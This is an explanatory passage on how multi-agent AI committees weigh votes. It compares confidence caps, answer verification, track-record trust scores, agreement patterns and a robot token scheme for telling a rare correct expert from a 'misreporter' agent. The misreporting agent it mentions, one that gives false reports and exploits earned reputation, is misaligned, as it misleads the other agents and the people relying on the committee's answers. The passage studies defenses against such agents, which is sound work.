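From the outside, a lone expert looks much like a lone misreporter. If the seventh member of the committee really is right 99% of the time, equal votes overrule it whenever at least four of the other six are wrong, which happens on 7% of questions. Capping confidence at 0.9 means the expert is overruled only when at least five of the others are wrong, which happens on 1% of questions. Trimming one vote from each end does no better than equal votes here, because it removes the expert's vote, which is the most extreme.

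If Jlassi and colleagues' memory system could not separate a correct new claim from an old error, it might store both, but it would keep using the error until better evidence arrived.

Letting members judge the answers they receive helps an expert most when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find, as with many mathematical proofs. The expert can then prevail over any number of colleagues, even before it has a track record. When checking an answer is as hard as finding it, the colleagues reject the right answer for the same reasons they missed it.

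An expert gains weight from its record only after it has answered enough questions. With 25 right answers and no mistakes, it would have a weight of 3.26, enough to outvote three united colleagues with an accuracy of 0.7, but not four. Its record may not carry over to new subjects. Jlassi and colleagues keep separate trust scores for each subject, so an agent with an excellent record in programming starts at a neutral 0.5 in medicine. This stops a misreporter from using a reputation it earned in another subject, but it delays a real expert just as much.

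Comparing how often members agree can identify an expert without a record of right answers, provided the other members err independently. In that case, the expert agrees with each colleague about 70% of the time, while the colleagues agree with each other 58% of the time. If the colleagues are copies of one model, they tend to make the same errors and so agree with each other more than with the expert.

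Under Zhao and colleagues' token scheme, the first robot to find food can still win the vote, because the others go and look. If it detects something their sensors miss, it loses at least a third of its tokens even though its report was accurate, and its next report will probably count for less.
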